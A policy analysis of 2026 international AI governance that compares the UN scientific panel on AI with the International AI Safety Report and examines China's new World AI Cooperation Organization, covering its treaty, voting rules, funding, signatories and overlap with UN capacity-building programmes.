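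Chinese experts help produce both reports. The UN Panel's two Chinese members are Jian Wang, the founder of Alibaba Cloud, and Haitao Song, who heads the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Institute. They serve in a personal capacity and have promised not to take instructions from any government.

China also nominated a member of the Safety Report's Expert Advisory Panel. The report's senior advisers include Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, was one of its writers.

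China voted for the UN Panel and nominated an adviser to the Safety Report, so it has an official link to both. The United States voted against the Panel and nominated nobody to the Report, though American scientists work on both. China's government does not necessarily accept every finding, but its involvement means that neither project presents simply a Western view of AI, and Chinese officials would find it hard to dismiss either one on that ground.

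*First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), a commentary from China's Fudan University, praises the UN report for replacing "a competition of opinions" with a consensus based on evidence, and for putting the Global South at the centre. It notes that the funding came mainly from developed countries, and asks for more work on shared computing power and on export controls for chips. Export controls are a major dispute between China and the United States, so a panel with members from both countries may find them hard to handle.

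WAICO does not appear to plan a scientific assessment. The functions Magliveras lists from its founding agreement do not include reviewing evidence on AI. WAICO's members have said they intend to support the UN's work on AI, so they could use the UN Panel's reports instead of creating a third panel.

### Whether to merge the two reports

Only the Safety Report states a plan for dividing the work. Bengio and colleagues narrowed its scope to emerging risks, partly to complement the UN Panel, which was to cover broader effects, such as those on human rights and fairness. They published this plan nine days before the Panel's members began their term.

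The UN Panel has not narrowed its own scope in return. Its mandate covers all non-military risks, and its July report proposed briefs on the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance, among other subjects. But its first brief was about loss of control, which is central to the Safety Report's field. The incident was important enough to justify this, but the overlap shows how quickly an informal division of work can break down.

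The best reason to merge the two reports is that they duplicate work. Few people can assess the most advanced AI systems, and some already work on both reports. Bengio does, as do Bernhard Schölkopf of Germany and Teresa Ludermir of Brazil, who are members of the UN Panel and senior advisers to the Safety Report. A merged report could combine the technical depth of one with the wider membership of the other. Small governments would also no longer have to compare two long documents that define the same terms differently.

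But a merger would carry political risks. The General Assembly could weaken or close the UN Panel after 2027, and a Safety Report merged into it would be lost as well. The Panel's limit to non-military subjects would apply to all the merged work, which could make it harder to study biological weapons or cyberattacks by states. A text that 40 people from 37 countries must broadly accept may also be more cautious than one a small team can finish on its own authority.

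Governments can also check the two reports against each other, but the check is weaker than it could be. The reports share a leader and some advisers, and the UN Panel relies on the Safety Report for several of its claims, so governments should not count their agreement as two independent confirmations. The check would be stronger if one report had a different chair.

It seems wiser to keep both reports until governments decide the UN Panel's future. The Safety Report's future is also insecure, because it has no legal mandate and depends heavily on Britain. In the meantime, the two teams could agree on common definitions and publish a joint list of who covers what. Neither step would need a new resolution, and Bengio is in a position to propose both.

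## Why China founded its own organisation while backing the UN

China voted for the UN Panel's members in February 2026 and, five months later, signed the treaty for WAICO, an AI organisation outside the UN. Chinese officials present WAICO as support for the UN, whose work on AI China has backed since 2023. China first supported talks about a new AI institution at the UN, then founded one itself in Shanghai.

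### From the UN to Shanghai

President Xi Jinping announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, about two weeks before the Bletchley Park summit, at a forum on the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. China's UN ambassador sent the text to the Secretary-General within a week, according to the United Nations' *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023). The final paragraph of the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) supports talks "within the United Nations framework" on an international institution to govern AI. China also objected to "exclusive groups" that hold back other countries' AI and to "unilateral coercive measures", a phrase Beijing often uses for American export controls.

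In 2024 China sponsored a resolution on AI capacity building, which the General Assembly adopted by consensus. China and Zambia then co-chaired a Group of Friends, an informal group of UN members interested in the subject. The group includes eighty countries and UN entities, according to *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026), an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. The group gave China practice in leading developing countries on AI without a treaty or a secretariat.

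On 26 July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO and China released the 13-point *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2025). The plan does not mention WAICO, but it calls for events to match supply and demand in the AI industry, a task that later became one of WAICO's functions.

China proposed WAICO exactly a month before the General Assembly created the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue, so disappointment with those bodies was not the reason. But by July the draft resolution already pointed to a yearly discussion that would make no decisions, rather than the kind of institution China had wanted to discuss in 2023.

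Xi presented the proposal himself on 1 November 2025, at the summit of the Asia-Pacific forum APEC in South Korea. According to Fudan University, he wanted the organisation to cover development strategies, governance rules and technological standards, a much wider brief than training. Tanner and colleagues note that the United States skipped the leaders' part of the summit.

Preparations sped up in June 2026, when the Chinese government also presented a white paper on global governance. In July Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai in person for the first time. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi (2026) listed WAICO alongside the 2023 initiative and the 2024 resolution as Chinese contributions to AI governance.

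Basu attributes this activity partly to China's experience with the internet. China had to accept rules that the United States had largely shaped, and for years it sought influence abroad mainly by exporting equipment. With AI, it is also trying to shape the rules and institutions early, and the American withdrawal from international bodies has given it an opportunity to do so.

This explains the timing better than the choice of a separate organisation, since China could have used the same opening inside the UN. China probably chose a separate organisation partly to control the agenda. At the UN, 193 governments must agree on mandates and money, and American diplomats can contest each step. In Shanghai, China could start with its own draft and with governments that wanted to join. Chinese officials do not give this reason in public, and say instead that they are answering a call from the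 Global South.

### How Chinese officials describe the UN's role

Official wording has varied:

- In the 2025 action plan, China urged governments to take the UN "as the main channel".
- On 17 July 2026 Xi asked them to recognise the UN's "important role".
- The same day, foreign minister Wang Yi spoke of the UN's "primary role" in AI, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi Meets with U.N. Secretary-General António Guterres* (2026).
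- The conference's closing text, in Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), refers to the UN's "central role" in global governance.
- On 31 July Fu Cong, China's UN ambassador, called the UN "the main channel and the main platform", as China Daily (2026) reported.

The difference in wording is poor evidence that China has downgraded the UN. Xi's phrase is the weakest, and a leader's words usually matter most in Chinese politics, but Wang and Fu used stronger terms on the same day and two weeks later. Small variations can also come from translation.

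China does not support every UN forum equally. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a free-expression group, writes in CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) that Beijing prefers government-led processes. It is less keen on the Internet Governance Forum, where companies and civil society have a larger role.

### Other Chinese-led bodies

The World Data Organization opened in Beijing on 30 March 2026. Its nickname, the "WTO for data", is misleading because governments make the rules in the World Trade Organization, whereas this is a non-governmental body, according to SESEC's *World Data Organization Launches in Beijing as “WTO for Data”* (2026). Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Ambassador Kah Featured at the World Data Organization* reports 200 members from more than 40 countries. The organisation hopes to become an influential centre for data governance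 by about 2030, according to Cheng's *China inaugurates World Data Organization in Beijing* (2026). The chair of the UN's Commission on Science and Technology for Development attended the launch.

China also works on AI through BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India and South Africa. A China-BRICS centre for AI development and cooperation opened in Shanghai in January 2025. Basu expects China to use WAICO to expand and connect such centres.

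The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO), a security and economic bloc centred on Asia, agreed on a roadmap for AI cooperation in June 2025. In September its leaders issued a declaration backing the UN's central role in decisions on AI and calling for coordination of "development strategies, governance rules, and technical standards". Xi described WAICO's work in almost the same words two months later. The declaration, in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*, names nine of the SCO's ten members, all except India. At least six of the nine have since signed the WAICO agreement.

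WAICO therefore continues work that China had begun in smaller groups, this time in an organisation that any state can apply to join.

### Three readings of WAICO

Officials and analysts disagree about what WAICO is for. Their explanations lead to different expectations.

| Reading | What to expect | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| WAICO supplements the UN | Practical help for members and regular work with UN bodies | Rules that compete with the UN's work |
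| WAICO prepares positions for the UN | Members agree on a line in Shanghai and defend it together at the UN | Members who argue for different things at the UN |
| WAICO is a rival centre | Separate rules and standards, with less effort and money for the UN | Continued investment in UN bodies by China and other members |

#### A supplement to the UN

Beijing presents WAICO as a way to support the UN. Fu told delegates in New York that it would reinforce the UN's work through capacity building, policy dialogue, technical cooperation and practical uses of AI. Wang told Guterres that its purposes were to make AI benefit humanity, help the Global South and support the UN.

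Guterres (2026) was friendly but careful about WAICO in his Shanghai speech, *Technology that will shape the future of humanity*. He called it the "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, then said that every nation needs a seat at the table and that the table "has now been built through the Global Dialogue". He also asked for support for two UN projects whose aims resemble WAICO's. One is a network of centres for AI capacity building, to which more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated institutions. The other is a Global Fund for AI, on which he planned to make recommendations.

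China and the UN gave different accounts of his visit. In the Chinese version, Guterres told Wang that the UN would support WAICO "in playing an important role". The United Nations' *Daily Press Briefing by the Office of the Spokesperson for the Secretary-General* mentioned the meeting without details and summarised the speech without naming WAICO. The omission may mean little, since the briefing also covered several wars and disasters. But only the Chinese account includes the promise of support, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026.

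His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, was more direct at Fu's briefing. Gill wanted different initiatives to complement one another but said the UN "should remain the inclusive home for AI governance".

Chinese officials have been vague about how WAICO and the UN would work together. When a journalist asked on 17 July how WAICO relates to the UN's AI bodies, foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian replied that China was committed to AI governance "under the UN framework" but named no formal link (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026*, 2026).

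China's actions fit its claim to support both the UN and WAICO. It voted for the UN Panel, nominated a centre for the UN network and used the conference statement to back the Panel and the Dialogue. But nobody has agreed how to divide the work between the two organisations. WAICO is to coordinate members' strategies and technical standards, while the Global Dialogue covers how different governance approaches can fit together. WAICO could supplement the UN's training programmes and still compete with the UN over rules.

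#### A place to prepare UN positions

Basu wrote in May 2026, two months before the signing, that China would probably use WAICO to build an early consensus among members and then coordinate their positions at the UN. Veronika Blablová, of the Slovak research institute CEIAS, also thinks WAICO could give China "a standing constituency for its UN positions". Caster expects members to promote Chinese approaches in other forums that still have more influence.

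On this view, China has good reason to support both, because a group of allies is useful only if the UN matters. China has already organised allies this way through the Group of Friends. WAICO's 38 members, about a fifth of the UN's membership, could not win a vote alone, but a prepared group can shape the text in consensus-based talks.

There is no public sign that WAICO members have done this yet. WAICO is still being set up, so they have had little chance to agree on anything. In the week after the signing, China took a position paper on cyber governance and "digital sovereignty" to a UN meeting on information security (The Next Web, *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*, 2026). The paper was China's own, not a joint WAICO text. The talks on common understandings at the Global Dialogue in May 2027 will be a better test.

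Agreement may be hard to reach. Brazil and Serbia belong to GPAI and have accepted OECD principles that cover human rights and democratic values, which China interprets very differently. Basu doubts that developing countries will adopt China's state-centred model in full, because Chinese and Russian cyber diplomacy achieved little over the past decade. He also observed that they had not yet backed the proposed organisation. Dozens have since signed, but joining commits them to very little on issues such as censorship or surveillance.

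#### A rival centre

Caixin Global (2026) describes WAICO as operating outside the UN system. That is legally correct, but it does not by itself make WAICO a rival to the UN, since the OECD is also outside the UN system and still works with it.

WAICO's mandate is better evidence. The RCC, a group of communications authorities from former Soviet states, lists harmonising technical standards among WAICO's main functions. If WAICO's standards differed from those of the ITU or the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), members might have to choose between them. WAICO has issued none so far, and China supported both bodies in its 2025 action plan. European standard-setters also remain in contact. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs the AI committee of the European standards organisations, gave a keynote at the Shanghai conference's standards forum, according to CEN-CENELEC (2026).

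In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China calls WAICO a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies such as GPAI. She also sees it as a way to get developing countries to use Chinese technology, though she doubts it will have much appeal until a broader range of countries joins.

IAPP's *China promotes AI sovereignty and open models* (2026), a commentary from an association of privacy professionals, suggests that WAICO is a response to Pax Silica, the US-led group on supply chains. China proposed WAICO five months before the United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025, so the dates do not support this explanation of its origin. American competition may still have encouraged China to move quickly in 2026.

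The evidence of rivalry is therefore stronger for Western-led groups than for the UN. China has little reason to weaken the UN, where developing countries form a majority and the United States was almost alone in opposing the UN Panel.

All three readings may overstate WAICO's importance. According to Tanner and colleagues, participants at the Brookings event in July described it as more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. Blablová thinks it looks mostly like a way to group projects China already runs with individual countries.

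### What members want from it

Kazakhstan has been the most ambitious. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev said in Shanghai that WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping global AI, according to Xinhua. He also proposed that Kazakhstan host its Central Asian office, Caixin Global reported. Three weeks earlier, Kazakhstan had joined Pax Silica, which wants access to Kazakhstan's critical minerals. Belonging to both gives Tokayev leverage with Beijing and Washington.

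Pakistan's UN ambassador, Asim Iftikhar Ahmad, said developing countries need data, computing capacity, models and technical support to build and adapt AI themselves, not just finished AI products. A Zambian diplomat said at the same briefing that computing power was the main constraint for most African countries.

China may not satisfy all of these hopes. It has promised training places and promotes its openly available models, but it was also considering limits on foreign access to some of its leading models, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post (2026).

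The reasons Brazil and Indonesia joined are less clear from the public record. Indonesia's call in Geneva for "capacity before compliance" fits WAICO's emphasis on capacity building. Brazil stayed in GPAI, so WAICO is an additional option for it. This matches Basu's observation that developing countries prefer to work with several powers for their own ends.

### Reactions in Washington, Brussels and New Delhi

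The US State Department responded by drafting a letter to the 35 signatories of an American statement on AI, Reuters reported. The draft says "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and describes Pax Silica as incompatible with membership of "duplicative initiatives". It does not name China or WAICO, but an American official told Reuters that countries "can't have it both ways". Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both Pax Silica and WAICO.

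The letter was undated, and the State Department had still not sent it about a month after the WAICO signing, according to The Next Web. If Washington enforces such a rule, it could create the two camps that some participants at the Brookings event feared. Governments that joined WAICO for training or computing power would then have to treat membership as taking a side.

The United States and China can still agree on general language. On 2 September 2026, innovation ministers from the G20, including China's, issued a consensus statement on emerging technologies. China's support makes the statement a weak example of an American answer to WAICO, though *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026), an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, presents it as the beginnings of one.

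The EU does not appear to have taken an official position on WAICO. In Geneva, it stressed the UN's universal membership and called the Dialogue the first dedicated meeting on AI governance for all UN members (European Union, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, 2026). Caster wants a firmer response, arguing that Serbia's decision to become a founding member should be a wake-up call for Europe because it lends a European state's legitimacy to an alternative to rights-based AI rules.

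India stayed out of WAICO, although Brazil, Russia and South Africa joined. A commentary from Ludovika, a Hungarian university's website, attributes this partly to Pakistan's membership and its reliance on Chinese weapons in its recent conflict with India. The Indian government does not appear to have explained its decision. Pakistan's membership is unlikely to be the whole reason, since India belongs to the SCO with both Pakistan and China. India also has its own claim to lead the Global South on AI, having hosted the New Delhi summit five months before the signing in Shanghai.

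## What the WAICO agreement says

A government that ratifies the WAICO agreement takes on few duties beyond paying a yearly contribution. China appears to have no more votes than Lesotho. But the agreement leaves most of WAICO's working rules to a Council that could start with only three members, and China is almost certain to be one of them.

Digital Watch has put a copy of the agreement online, and SESEC was citing it by 7 August 2026. Early reports that the operative details were not public are therefore out of date. Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean in Greece, analysed most of the main articles the same month.

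### Purposes and functions

Article 2 gives WAICO four purposes. Members are to develop AI that serves people and is available to all, and to expand cooperation in an "open, fair, just and non-discriminatory" environment. They are also to make AI more accessible to countries that lack it, and to deal with AI's risks together while promoting safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy systems.

Article 3 limits WAICO to civilian AI, as resolution 79/325 does for the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue. It then lists six functions:

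- matching supply and demand among members
- cooperating on capacity building
- aligning and coordinating development strategies, governance rules and technical standards
- cooperating on science and technology, including open-source AI
- promoting global AI governance and convergence with the UN's work
- cooperating with other international organisations

None of the six functions is specifically about safety. Dealing with risks is one of the agreement's purposes, but unlike capacity building, it has no function of its own. Members could still work on safety through common governance rules or joint research.

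The third function is the most ambitious. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) summarises part of it as "harmonizing technical standards", which suggests one set of standards for all members. But aligning and coordinating could mean only that members compare their rules, explain the differences and recognise each other's tests.

According to SESEC, WAICO's principles include respect for national sovereignty and for the diversity of civilisations. The OECD AI Principles directly name human rights and democracy, but neither SESEC nor Magliveras mentions them among WAICO's aims. WAICO covers human rights only indirectly, because it follows the purposes of the UN Charter, which include promoting respect for human rights. Members could cite the Charter to raise surveillance or censorship, or cite sovereignty to avoid the subject.

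WAICO is not a regulator. Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026) proposed a stronger organisation of the same name that would settle disputes, run a shared pool of computing power and operate a facility for evaluating the most advanced models. Magliveras mentions none of these powers when describing the agreement that governments signed.

He thinks binding principles are possible later but cites no article that would let the Council impose them. An international body normally needs its founding treaty to grant that power. The functions in Article 3 are mostly about cooperation and consensus, so a government that disliked a WAICO guideline would have a good case for ignoring it.

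### Joining, leaving and amending

Article 10 sets no conditions for states that want to join WAICO, whereas GPAI has entry requirements. The lack of conditions suits governments that have no AI law and few specialists, but it also means that membership is little evidence of how a government uses or regulates AI at home.

Only states can join WAICO, so the EU's member countries could join but the EU itself cannot, although it did join GPAI. Magliveras expects the member countries to stay out because they already have binding rules on AI. That reason is weak on its own, because China has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023 and still founded WAICO. Doubts about human rights and pressure from Washington seem more likely to keep European governments out.

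Under Article 17, a member can leave WAICO by giving at least a year's written notice, but it must still pay whatever it owes. The OECD's founding convention also requires twelve months' notice.

Magliveras does not discuss how members can amend the agreement. The amendment rule could matter a great deal, because an amendment might give the Council new powers. If a treaty has no amendment rule, a change binds only the parties that accept it, but the founding treaties of many organisations, including the UN Charter, let a large majority change the text for everyone. A government worried about what WAICO might become should check the amendment rule before ratifying.

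### The Council and the Secretariat

Article 5 creates only two organs, a Council of all members and a Secretariat. The Council elects a Chairperson at its annual plenary session "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution". The agreement does not define the Chairperson's powers.

Neither Magliveras nor SESEC explains how members will choose the head of the Secretariat. The choice matters because WAICO has no smaller executive board, and dozens of governments that hold one regular plenary a year cannot closely supervise daily work. The Secretariat will therefore probably decide which projects to prepare and which countries to approach first.

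The Council can also set up subsidiary bodies and working groups, and could use them to keep a closer watch on the staff.

Only states and intergovernmental organisations can become observers, which excludes companies and civil-society groups. These may give WAICO money under Article 9 if the Council approves, but neither SESEC nor Magliveras describes a right for them to attend its meetings. A technology company could therefore help fund WAICO while a digital-rights group had no way to comment on what the money was for. The Council could fix this by inviting outsiders into its working groups, much as GPAI and the Global Dialogue already include them.

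### How the Council votes

Under Article 7, members make decisions at plenary sessions, which at least two-thirds of all members must attend. They first seek consensus, meaning a text to which nobody objects. If they cannot agree "after every effort has been exhausted", a draft passes with the support of two-thirds of the members present and voting.

If all 38 founders ratify, the two-thirds quorum is 26 members. If exactly 26 attend and all of them vote, the two-thirds majority needed for a decision is 18, so fewer than half of WAICO's members could decide for all of them. If all 38 attend and vote, a decision needs 26 votes.

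Only states that have ratified count towards these numbers, so the thresholds will be much lower at first.

| Members that have ratified | Quorum | Votes needed if only a quorum votes | Votes needed if all members vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

Magliveras gives slightly lower figures. He calculates that 13 votes could pass a decision among 29 members, but 13 out of 20 is just under two-thirds. He also warns that one vote might be enough when WAICO has three members. That could happen only if two attended and one abstained.

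Abstentions could lower the thresholds further. In the UN General Assembly, a country that abstains does not count as "voting". If WAICO adopts the same practice and eight of the 26 members at a meeting abstain, 12 votes will be enough.

The rule also lets a large minority stop a decision. With 38 members, 13 can block a draft by voting against it when everyone votes, or prevent a quorum by staying away. SESEC's list of signatories includes 13 African states, which together could block any proposal, including one from China.

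A WAICO member that objects to a decision can only force a vote, whereas a single government in GPAI can block the decision. This makes deadlock less likely in WAICO, but it means that a government can lose on a subject it cares about. Someone must judge when members have made "every effort" to agree. If the rules of procedure leave this to the Chairperson, the office will have more influence than its vague description suggests.

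### Who pays

Under Article 9, members pay annual contributions to WAICO. It may also accept gifts of money from governments, international organisations, companies, individuals and others, provided that the Council approves them and they do not distort WAICO's purposes or functions. WAICO can also keep "lawful revenue generated from cooperative projects", which Magliveras takes to mean that it could charge for services.

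The Council sets the annual contributions, starting from each member's contribution class in the Universal Postal Union. The Postal Union has ten ordinary classes and an extra one for the least developed countries, and countries in higher classes pay more. The Council may also consider how developed a member is and how much it can afford.

Magliveras finds it unclear why the drafters chose a postal model. One practical advantage is that the classes already exist. The Asian-Pacific Postal Union (APPU) used the same basis for its dues until 2018. It later looked for a "sustainable, fair and equitable" system that would consider members' development as well as their Universal Postal Union class, according to APPU's *Development of Financial Contributions System* (2025). WAICO's formula combines both elements from the start, but the amounts are still undecided.

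Voluntary contributions could matter more than the dues. Magliveras presumes that the "governments" that may make extra contributions are those of non-members. If the Council reads the word more broadly, to include members, China could pay for programmes far beyond its assessed share. He mentions no duty to publish contributions, whereas the UN must publish voluntary contributions to the Global Dialogue.

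Project revenue creates another risk. WAICO is supposed to match members that need AI with suppliers, and it may earn money from cooperative projects. If WAICO came to depend on this income, its Secretariat would have a reason to favour suppliers with money to spend. Among suppliers from member countries, Chinese companies are the most obvious candidates. The Council could reduce the risk by including rules on open tendering and conflicts of interest when it writes the financial regulations.

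### China's formal and informal power

Magliveras gives each member one vote in his calculations and mentions no veto or permanent seat for China. With three members, the other two could outvote China. China could block a decision alone only if just two members voted. In a Council of 38, it would need 12 allies to do so.

The WAICO agreement gives China no veto like the one it has in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, a development bank that opened in Beijing in 2016. China holds more than a quarter of the bank's votes, so it can block major decisions that need a three-quarters majority. The lack of a comparable veto makes WAICO membership easier to defend for governments that don't want to appear to be joining a Chinese bloc.

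China has more informal than formal power in WAICO. Magliveras calls WAICO a project "devised and so far executed by one state". China proposed the organisation, hosts it and is leading the preparations. Most other members have limited technical capabilities, as SESEC points out, so many of the experts, models and training places will probably come from China. A formally equal member can vote against a project but will find it harder to offer an alternative.

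According to CEIAS, institutions build this kind of influence by bringing governments together, training officials, setting technical standards and coordinating research, which over time shapes what people accept as good international practice. A ministry whose staff learned to test AI systems with one country's methods may keep using them without having voted to adopt them. SESEC leaves open whether WAICO's members will develop a real variety of approaches or adopt standards led by China.

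Hosting an organization does not by itself give a country control of it. France hosts the OECD, and few people regard it as an instrument of French policy. But other rich members pay much of the OECD's budget and supply many of its experts. WAICO's independence will depend on whether members such as Brazil, Indonesia, Russia and South Africa also contribute money and experts. The nationality of its senior staff and the share of its budget that China pays will be better evidence of that independence than the voting rule.

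### Who has signed and ratified

Twenty-nine states signed the agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, a number Stan (2026) reported that day in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*. Hárs (2026), in *WAICO emerges*, gives the date as 17 July, a day late, and says 29 heads of state and government signed. Not every signatory held such a post, since foreign minister Wang Yi signed for China, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

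Eight more states signed two weeks later, Dominica on 30 July and the other seven on 31 July, Chinese state television reported. Brunei and Togo sent ministers, while diplomats already in Beijing signed for the rest. Like the first 29 states, the eight must still ratify the agreement. SESEC writes that they "acceded", but that term usually means joining a treaty without having signed it.

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July 2026 |
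|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| The Americas | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

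The table lists 37 countries and follows SESEC's regional grouping, which places Russia in Asia. Cao and Sun reported that the foreign ministry counted 38 founders, but that count does not show which country is missing from the table.

SESEC also cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 states have nearly half the world's territory and population. The population figure looks too high, because the countries' populations add up to about 40% of the world total. China accounts for more than two-fifths of their combined population.

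The agreement needs three ratifications to enter into force and has only China's, of 6 November. Under most treaties, a ratification counts internationally only once the state has deposited its ratification document with whoever keeps the original treaty. The Chinese legislature's one-sentence decision does not mention this deposit, but it should be a formality for a host government that wants WAICO to start.

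No other founder appears to have ratified the agreement by early December 2026. Only two more ratifications are needed to create the organisation legally, and the remaining 35 signatories would be outside it until they ratified too. Magliveras worries that such a small WAICO could become little more than a bilateral arrangement. He sees the low threshold as a way to start early, but thinks the organisation's future would be uncertain if membership did not grow.

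### What the first Council has to settle

WAICO has a treaty, a host city and a list of signatories, but it has no Council that can take decisions until the treaty enters into force. According to SESEC, it was still settling its leadership in August. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun told reporters in November that China was working to get the organisation running, with a focus on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South.

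Much of what governments and companies would want to know depends on decisions that nobody has taken yet.

| Subject | Settled in the agreement | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Chairperson | The Council elects one, with regard to geographical balance | The Chairperson's powers |
| Head of the Secretariat | The Secretariat carries out the Council's decisions | Who leads it |
| Contributions | Postal Union classes are the starting point | The scale, the amounts and the financial regulations |
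| Members' duties on AI | General aims and cooperation | Whether the Council will adopt rules or standards, and what legal force they would have |
| Companies and civil society | They may donate with the Council's approval | Whether they can join working groups or comment on decisions |

The states that ratify first will have a large say in these choices. If the Council met with three members, two votes could adopt the rules of procedure and the financial regulations. A country that ratified a year later would join under those rules. If the Council had grown to 38 members by then, changing them over opposition could take as many as 26 votes.

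Governments with strong views on WAICO therefore have a reason to ratify early, even if they have doubts about it. Brazil or South Africa, for example, could press for a published budget or a role for civil society while the Council is still small. The early members could also put off the most important rules until more signatories have ratified, or adopt temporary ones and review them later. That would slow WAICO down but give the other founders a better reason to treat the organisation as their own.

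## Training, computing power and technical standards: where the work overlaps

WAICO will probably begin with training and with matching countries that need AI with suppliers, since members can start both without agreeing on rules. UN agencies already train officials, and the UN plans its own matching service. The overlap is greatest in short courses, which many organisations offer. Few of them give away computing power, which costs far more.

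### What the UN has proposed and what it has funded

In July 2025 Guterres sent the General Assembly a plan to fund AI capacity building, *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (United Nations, 2025). It sorts countries into five tiers. Those at the bottom have unreliable electricity and internet connections, few specialists and usually no AI strategy, while those at the top train their own large models. In 2024, 59% of UN members had no national AI strategy, including 84% of the least developed countries.

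Private investors rarely put money into AI in the lowest tiers because the likely returns are too low for the risk. Guterres therefore proposed using grants to give each of these countries a basic minimum of computing power, data, skills and models they could adapt. His plan has three parts:

- a Global Fund for AI, starting with $1 billion to $3 billion, to move a group of countries out of the lowest tier within two to four years
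- a platform where existing funders would compare their plans and avoid paying for the same thing twice
- a matching service for gifts in kind, such as computing credits or courses

Governments and foundations would provide most of the fund's money. Guterres also suggested that large technology companies could donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. One of his models is a charge on airline tickets that has raised more than $2.5 billion for global health since 2006, although passengers have to pay that charge and the companies' donations would be voluntary.

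The fund does not exist yet. In New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres set a target of $3 billion, which he called "a small price", according to UN News (2026). In July he was still promising to present recommendations soon, according to Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*. The UN's progress tracker, *Objective 5.9*, lists a single milestone for AI financing, the delivery of the 2025 report, and marks it completed. Nobody appears to have publicly pledged money to the fund by early December 2026.

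The UN-supported network of AI training centres has made more progress, partly because it can start without a large central budget. Saudi Arabia and Kenya began the talks that led to it. Representatives of 19 countries and organisations signed its cooperation framework in Geneva on 5 July 2026, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *UN-promoted global AI network established in Geneva* (2026).

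Speakers in Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* (2026) explained that each centre fills in an "offer sheet" of services it can provide. A Saudi centre, for example, offers an online AI course for women that 6,000 people from 86 countries finished in a year. But centres offer what they have, which may not be what other countries need most.

Several UN agencies run their own programmes. The ITU leads the AI Skills Coalition, a group of 50 partners that offers online courses. The UN Development Programme (UNDP) assesses how ready countries are to use AI and runs an AI Hub with Italy that gives African companies computing time. The UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) promotes AI in manufacturing, and companies including IBM and NTT DATA have promised it expertise, mentoring and funding, according to eTrade for all. Guterres wrote in 2025 that the agencies' programmes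 needed steadier funding and better coordination.

| Offer | What was announced | What has followed |
|---|---|---|
| Global Fund for AI | A target of $3 billion | No known pledges |
| African AI fund, from a 2025 summit on AI in Africa | $60 billion | Still preliminary in July 2025, when the UN reviewed such announcements |
| AI 10 Billion Initiative, from UNDP, the African Development Bank and others | Up to $10 billion | Partners began designing it in February 2026 |
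| AI Hub computing programme | 1.5 million hours of chip time | The hub chose at least 120 ventures to receive it |
| China's training pledge | 5,000 places over five years | No known count of places filled |

Most of the large sums are targets. Of the offers in the table, the AI Hub's computing programme, the smallest of those linked to the UN, has the clearest evidence of delivery.

### China's training places and WAICO's matching role

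China promised the 5,000 places in July 2026, at the World AI Conference. They are for developing countries in general, so a government does not have to join WAICO to benefit. Wu (2026), in the CGTN report *World AI Conference*, describes them as opportunities in "training and seminar programs", so a short seminar could count the same as a long course.

Spread evenly, China's pledge comes to 1,000 training places a year, or seven or eight for each of the 134 countries in the developing world's main bloc at the UN. India offers about 10,000 fully funded places a year across all subjects, including some on AI. The Chinese programme is modest, but a few places can matter a lot if they go to the officials who will write a country's AI rules or buy its systems. Danil Kerimi, who helps to oversee the UN's intellectual property agency, told CGTN that the promise was "a real number that will have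 to be met".

According to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), Xi also promised centres for AI applications with regional groups such as the African Union and the Arab League, and the use of Mazu, a Chinese weather-warning system, in 30 countries. These are China's own commitments. WAICO could later help carry them out, but it has no programme yet.

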